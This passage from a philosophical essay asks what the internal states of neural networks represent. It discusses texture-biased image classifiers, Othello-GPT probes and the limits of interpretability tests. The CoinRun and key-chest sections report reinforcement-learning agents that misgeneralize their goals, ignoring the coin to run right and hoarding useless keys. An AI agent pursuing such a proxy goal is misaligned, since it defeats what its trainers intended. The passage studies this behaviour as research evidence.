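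The more generous reading also leaves it unclear which further training is relevant. More video from the same field might make the state respond to cows, while video from a field full of fibreglass cows might make it respond to anything cow-shaped. For an animal, the relevant environment is roughly where it lives, but for a frozen network somebody would have to choose one. The 100 copies of BERT illustrate a further problem, although Buckner's theory does not apply to them directly because they learned from labels. They began with the same pre-trained weights and the same examples, but further training took them to different solutions. Buckner accepts that a state may be poised between two contents, and that learning may eventually split it in two.

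Language models complicate the matter because they can adapt during a conversation while their weights stay the same. Singh and colleagues' models could correctly label characters that had never occurred in their training, using only the examples in front of them. This doesn't meet Buckner's requirement, because the models copied labels they had been given and did not discover any mistake of their own. A language model comes closer if it runs a piece of code, finds that its prediction about the result was wrong and then predicts better. However, Buckner also requires a correction to make the error less likely in future, and this one is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it. It is hard to say how long a correction would have to last, since an afternoon would presumably be enough for an adult mayfly, which may live for only a day.

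## What unfamiliar inputs and internal interventions can show

Most people who study a network cannot retrain it, but they can test the finished version. They can give it inputs in which properties that occurred together during training now occur separately, or change its internal states and observe the effect on its output. Such tests can reveal which of these properties the network depends on, though it is less obvious that they can reveal what its states represent.

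### A cat with an elephant's skin

In ordinary photographs, things with a cat's outline also have a cat's fur, so a network that labels photographs could rely on either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the two conflict, using a method that redraws one picture in the style of another. For example, they combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to produce a cat shape with an elephant's texture.

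Ten people and four networks classified 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories of object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. The networks also did worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, but they might have failed only because such pictures look so unlike photographs. The conflicting pictures are less open to this explanation because they look more natural. All four networks had also labelled every source picture correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" could recognise the cat in the original picture.

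Texture predicts ImageNet labels very well. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an outline, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, the share of its answers that matched shape rose from 22% to 81%.

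Counting a network's answers can exaggerate how much it depends on a cue. A network that distinguishes cows from camels and takes 51% of its output from the ground would classify every cow on sand as a camel, just like one that takes 80%, because the larger contribution decides the answer. Measuring each cue's share requires weakening one cue at a time and recording how much the score changes.

These four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their results are weak evidence about current models. Related tests provide more recent evidence. In those by Yang and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, still did much worse on pictures with a misleading feature than on ordinary questions.

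### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

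In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent did not seek out the coin, and kept moving to the right past it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which on its own might suggest a moderate interest in coins. But an agent can also run into a coin by accident, and a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more often if 2% of its training levels placed the coin randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere. The exceptions among the Waterbirds pictures helped much less, perhaps because the network could memorise them, which would be harder to do with newly generated levels.

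An agent that ignores the coin might be heading for the wall or simply going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The agent also has a critic, which estimates future reward and so guides the training of the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The same rewards had therefore trained the two components to depend on different things.

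Another of their games, a maze with keys and chests, separates a means from an end. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. In training, collecting keys had caused the agent's success rather than merely accompanying it, as catching flies causes a frog to be fed.

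### From response to function

These experiments are good evidence of what the systems respond to. But there is a simple argument that they cannot settle what any internal state represents:

1. A test on unfamiliar inputs shows what a finished network responds to.
2. A state's content depends on its function, which depends on what past selection favoured it for.
3. A state can respond to things that selection did not favour it for responding to.

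So the test does not fix the state's content.

The frog example makes the argument persuasive. Millikan and Neander agree that pellets trigger R but disagree about whether the frog is then mistaken, and testing it with more pellets would not settle their disagreement. Biologists have similarly tested toads with dummy prey, and both philosophers can accept the results.

The conclusion seems right, but a test can be evidence about a history without determining content. Once engineers freeze a network's weights, the mechanism that labels a strange cat "elephant" is the same one that labelled ordinary elephants correctly at the end of training. If texture produces the answer now, it very probably produced many of the correct answers then. A state's responses can in principle differ from its function, but an unchanged mechanism leaves much less room for this. A living frog is a poorer guide to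 its ancestors, because its visual system may have changed since R first spread.

This reply has limits because the final weights may be a poor guide to what lowered the loss early in training, although one can run the same test on any saved earlier checkpoints. The network might also respond to an unfamiliar input using parts that previously did very little. Singh and colleagues' models, for example, had spare induction heads that could do the job of the strongest one.

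### What follows for Neander and for Millikan

If the reply works, it solves most of the problem for Neander. If ResNet-50 got its elephants right mainly by responding to texture, then on her theory the state that produces its "elephant" score represents something like the texture of elephant skin. The network is then right about the cat, since the cat in the picture has that texture. Her theory still has to settle whether the content concerns the skin itself, the light from the skin or the pattern of pixels. A picture with conflicting cues cannot separate these, because changing the texture also changes the pixels.

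For Millikan, the test identifies only the cue that the producer of the state relied on, whereas content depends on what the consumer needed. The critic's function in CoinRun was to estimate the coming reward, which came only from the coin. A high estimate beside the wall was accurate in training because there was a coin there. It can therefore mean that a coin is close, and be false beside a bare wall. The critic's insensitivity to coins doesn't rule out this content, just as the frog's insensitivity to nutrition doesn't rule out content about food.

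It is harder to say what the states that determine the agent's moves would mean. Bergman's version of the theory leaves oxygen out of the content of R because oxygen was there whatever state the frog was in. In the training levels, the coin was likewise at the right-hand end whatever the agent was doing. By the same reasoning, these states would not be about the coin's position but about things that did vary, such as gaps and enemies. The coin's position would have been a better candidate for their content if it had sometimes changed.

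One could ignore history and judge a state by the predictions it leads to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a state that normally responds to dogs but that a horse triggers in poor light. If the system then confidently predicts that better light will reveal a dog, it has made a mistake. If it gives a dog and a horse equal chances, perhaps the state just means "dog, or horse in poor light". An advantage of this proposal is that one can test it on a finished network.

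The critic is a good case for this proposal because it predicts a reward beside a bare wall and none comes, so something has gone wrong whatever we think of its history. But we cannot determine from this failure what the state was about, since "a coin is close", "a reward is coming" and "the level is about to end" are all false there. The proposal also gives odd results for a language model that completes "Santa Claus lives at the" with "North Pole". The model has predicted the text very well, so by this standard it has made no mistake, even if one of its states represents Santa Claus as real.

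### Inside a network that predicts Othello moves

A network's internal states can carry information that the network never uses. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an internal state of a brain or machine carries information from whether that state is used. To find out whether a system uses the information, an experimenter has to change the state that carries it.

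The Othello experiments did this. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without giving it a board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

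Researchers trained probes to find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. A probe is a small, separate network that takes another network's internal activity as input. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The best one was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. This was evidence that the trained network's internal activity contained information about the state of the board.

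Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, and let the network continue. If the network used this information, it should have predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the alteration and 2.68 without it, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. For positions that no legal game can reach, the alteration reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The later layers therefore seem to use the state of the squares and not just recognise familiar lists of moves.

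That leaves open what the network represents about a square. Simple probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time about whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained simple probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

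The state means "mine" when described in terms of the players. Described in terms of colours, it means "black on an odd-numbered move, or white on an even-numbered one", because black normally plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones. The second description makes the content look disjunctive, so some disjunctions may come from the interpreter's vocabulary and not from the state.

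The interventions do not show which description is right. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity. This left an average of 0.10 errors, almost the same as the 0.12 with the colour-based method. Similar results are to be expected because, on any particular move, making a disc "mine" is the same as changing its colour, so both interventions aim to produce the same board.

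The better argument for "mine" is based on how the rest of the network could use the state. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour, so information about colour would be useful only together with information about whose turn it is. Much like Millikan's theory, this argument appeals to the needs of the state's consumer, which here is the rest of the network. It also fits the finding that some of the network's attention heads attend only to one player's moves.

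Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks. They give the example of a network that calculates gravitational forces and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the neuron represents the distance indirectly or the squared distance directly. Distances are never negative, so each quantity determines the other in every possible case. No experiment could settle which one the neuron represents, because changing one always changes the other.

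*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a more recent experiment on a network that had learned to predict moves from a million Othello games. After further training to output the true board, the network often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal next moves. Its states may therefore group together different boards that have the same legal moves. This makes "a board on which these moves are legal" a rival candidate for the content of those states, and one closer to what training rewarded. It is a strong candidate on Shea's rule, since legal moves explain the low loss most directly.

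Some of the earlier findings support this candidate, but others suggest that the network also uses the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves were often available in an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet changing the board state late in the game still changed the predictions in the right way, with an average of 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) still treats networks trained on Othello as evidence that language models can learn a system's structure and not merely memorise patterns. That could be true even if they sometimes learn something coarser than the full board.

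### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Many researchers use a stricter version of the Othello test. They write a simple algorithm and match its intermediate steps to parts of the network. They then replace the activity of one part with the activity it had for another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. If every swap gives the predicted output, the match has a perfect score.

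Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a perfect score singles out one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two middle layers of three units each and had learned to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs was on. A network can do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or by looking separately for the first without the second and the second without the first. The researchers tested two algorithms on this network, and both got a perfect score, each in several places.

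They also searched for parts of the network that could do the task alone and found many. The units in each part had several consistent interpretations. The researchers had fixed the purpose and the kind of explanation in advance, so these interpretations were not just descriptions of one mechanism in more or less detail.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, and its activity is 0 when neither is on, 0.4 when one is on and 1 when both are. If we count any activity above 0.2 as a "yes", the unit indicates that at least one input is on. If we count only activity above 0.7, it indicates that both are. We could also say that it indicates how many inputs are on. We can't use unfamiliar inputs to decide between these readings, because the example already covers all four possible combinations. We would have to look at how later units use the activity, and they might use it in more than one way.

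It is hard to know how much of this applies to large networks. A richer task puts more constraints on an explanation, but it also allows many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might either accept explanations that let them predict and control a network or require several kinds of evidence. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but they would not identify a single content, which a philosopher needs.

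Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. If this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Roughly, if each input produces distinct activity in the network, a powerful enough map can recover the input from that activity and compute the algorithm's steps itself.

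They confirmed this with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Tom were at the station, and Tom handed a ticket to", where the answer is "Ana". With a flexible enough map, the match between the algorithm and the models scored 100%, even though untrained models cannot do the task.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find functions by intervention alone. If function depends on training, an untrained network's states have no functions, yet they can pass the same test as a trained network's. Allowing only simple maps, such as weighted sums, avoids the problem, but there is evidence that networks encode some properties in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. But they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed,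 so a simple map may be a sign that training has shaped the state for a function. The Othello results are also less vulnerable to the problem than many, because the probes that worked on the trained network failed on the untrained copy.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

A single unit in a network often responds to things that have little in common. Suppose a unit in a network monitoring a farm track becomes active for both cows and bicycles. On the crude causal theory, the unit represents "cow or bicycle", so neither response is an error. Teleosemantics allows other answers, depending on how the two responses affected training.

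The unit's response to bicycles may be a failure. A state triggered by dogs, and by horses in poor light, also seems to have two unrelated triggers, but it may simply be a dog state that sometimes occurs in error. If the response to bicycles increased the loss in training, and persisted only because the updates had not removed it, the unit was not selected for it. To test this, one can suppress the unit's activity only on the training pictures that contain a bicycle. The response is probably a fault if the loss falls, but if the loss rises, the network was using it.

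Even if the network uses both responses, because it has to report bicycles as well as cows, the unit need not mean "cow or bicycle". A tongue helps with tasting and with swallowing, but its function is not "tasting or swallowing", because then a tongue that could swallow but not taste would be working perfectly. The unit might similarly have two functions and be able to fail at each.

However, a single unit may be the wrong thing to interpret. Suppose the first unit has an activity of 1 for either a cow or a bicycle, and a second has 1 for a cow and −1 for a bicycle. Half their sum is 1 for a cow and 0 for a bicycle, and half their difference (first minus second) is 0 for a cow and 1 for a bicycle. A later unit can calculate either quantity with ordinary weights. Each combination then has a definite function, although neither unit has one on its own.

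Training rewards a network's answers, not the meaning of its parts. The loss depends on all the units together, so a network could recognise everything perfectly with units that each respond to a strange assortment of things, as long as there were enough of them in the right arrangement. This doesn't show that the units have no functions, because gradient descent still calculates a separate correction for every weight. Each correction depends on what the other units are doing, and the first unit in the example is useful for detecting cows only because the second exists. This is a reason to look for functions in combinations of units.

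Sometimes a disjunctive content will be correct. If a later unit relies on the first unit alone, and uses it to stop a tractor, then cows and bicycles have something in common, because the tractor has to stop for both. "Obstacle" would then be a sensible content, and an interpreter who knew only what triggered the unit could easily miss it. Landau and Keren make the general point that content depends partly on what later parts of a system do with a state.

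Without some limit on moving from one unit to another, we could explain away any awkward response by choosing a different combination. Sutter and colleagues showed that a complicated enough combination can be found for almost any content. A reasonable limit is to consider only the combinations that later parts of the network use. In the farm network, half the sum would count if some later unit responded to it and the network reported fewer cows when an experimenter blocked it. If nothing responded to it, it would only be a calculation the experimenter could do.
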